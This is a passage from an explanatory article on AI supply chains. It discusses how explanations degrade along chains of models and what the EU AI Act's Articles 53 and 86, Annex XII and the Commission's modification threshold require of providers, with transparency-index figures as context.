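*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such arrangements as a graph, in which each model or dataset is a point with arrows leading to anything built from it. A company generally knows its direct suppliers but may know nothing about connections further back. If the shop buys customer chats for fine-tuning, and its model supplier has already used the same chats in pretraining, the assistant could become overconfident on questions like those in the chats. The shop would have no reason to check.

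Passing explanations along the chain does not fully solve the problem. Hopkins and colleagues consider a hiring tool that uses other companies' models to read applications and assess candidates. Its developer can't examine those models freely, so it has to base its own explanation on those its suppliers provide. They find that this explanation becomes less accurate as the chain gets longer or has more branches. As a rough illustration, if three companies' explanations are each independently right 90% of the time, all three are right only about 73% of the time.

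### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly the Act's term for a foundation model, to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, and input and output formats. The documentation must also describe the training data, including its type, where it came from and how the provider selected it.

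The architecture and release date could help the furniture shop narrow down which version it has, and the description of the data could show whether pretraining included shops' web pages. But Annex XII does not require the provider to supply a base model from before post-training, intermediate checkpoints or records of the training run. It also doesn't expressly require the provider to name an earlier model it built on. The shop could therefore receive everything Annex XII requires and still be unable to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

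These documents go to companies that build on the model, so the shop's customers have no right to them under Article 53. The public gets a summary of the training content, which is too general for tracing a single answer. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. That exemption often does little harm to stage attribution, because public weights allow comparisons that a document can't replace.

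A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself, with duties that cover only the modification. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company training all the weights of the same model would need roughly 5 trillion more. The shop's old chats would amount to far less. Llemma's additional training, at 37.5% of Llama 2's budget, would pass the threshold if one company had done all of it. Most companies that fine-tune models fall below the threshold, so they have no duty under Article 53 to document what they changed.

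Article 86 gives individuals a narrow right to an explanation. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. They can ask whoever made the decision for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's main duties for these high-risk systems do not yet apply, and a wrong answer about returning a mattress would not normally give anyone this right anyway.

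A rejected job applicant might learn under Article 86 that a low score for experience counted against her. That could help her challenge the decision, but the employer would not have to tell her, and may not know, whether the score reflected pretraining, the software company's fine-tuning or the employer's own instructions.

Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing they used, and how people use their models after release. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do and still sell its models.
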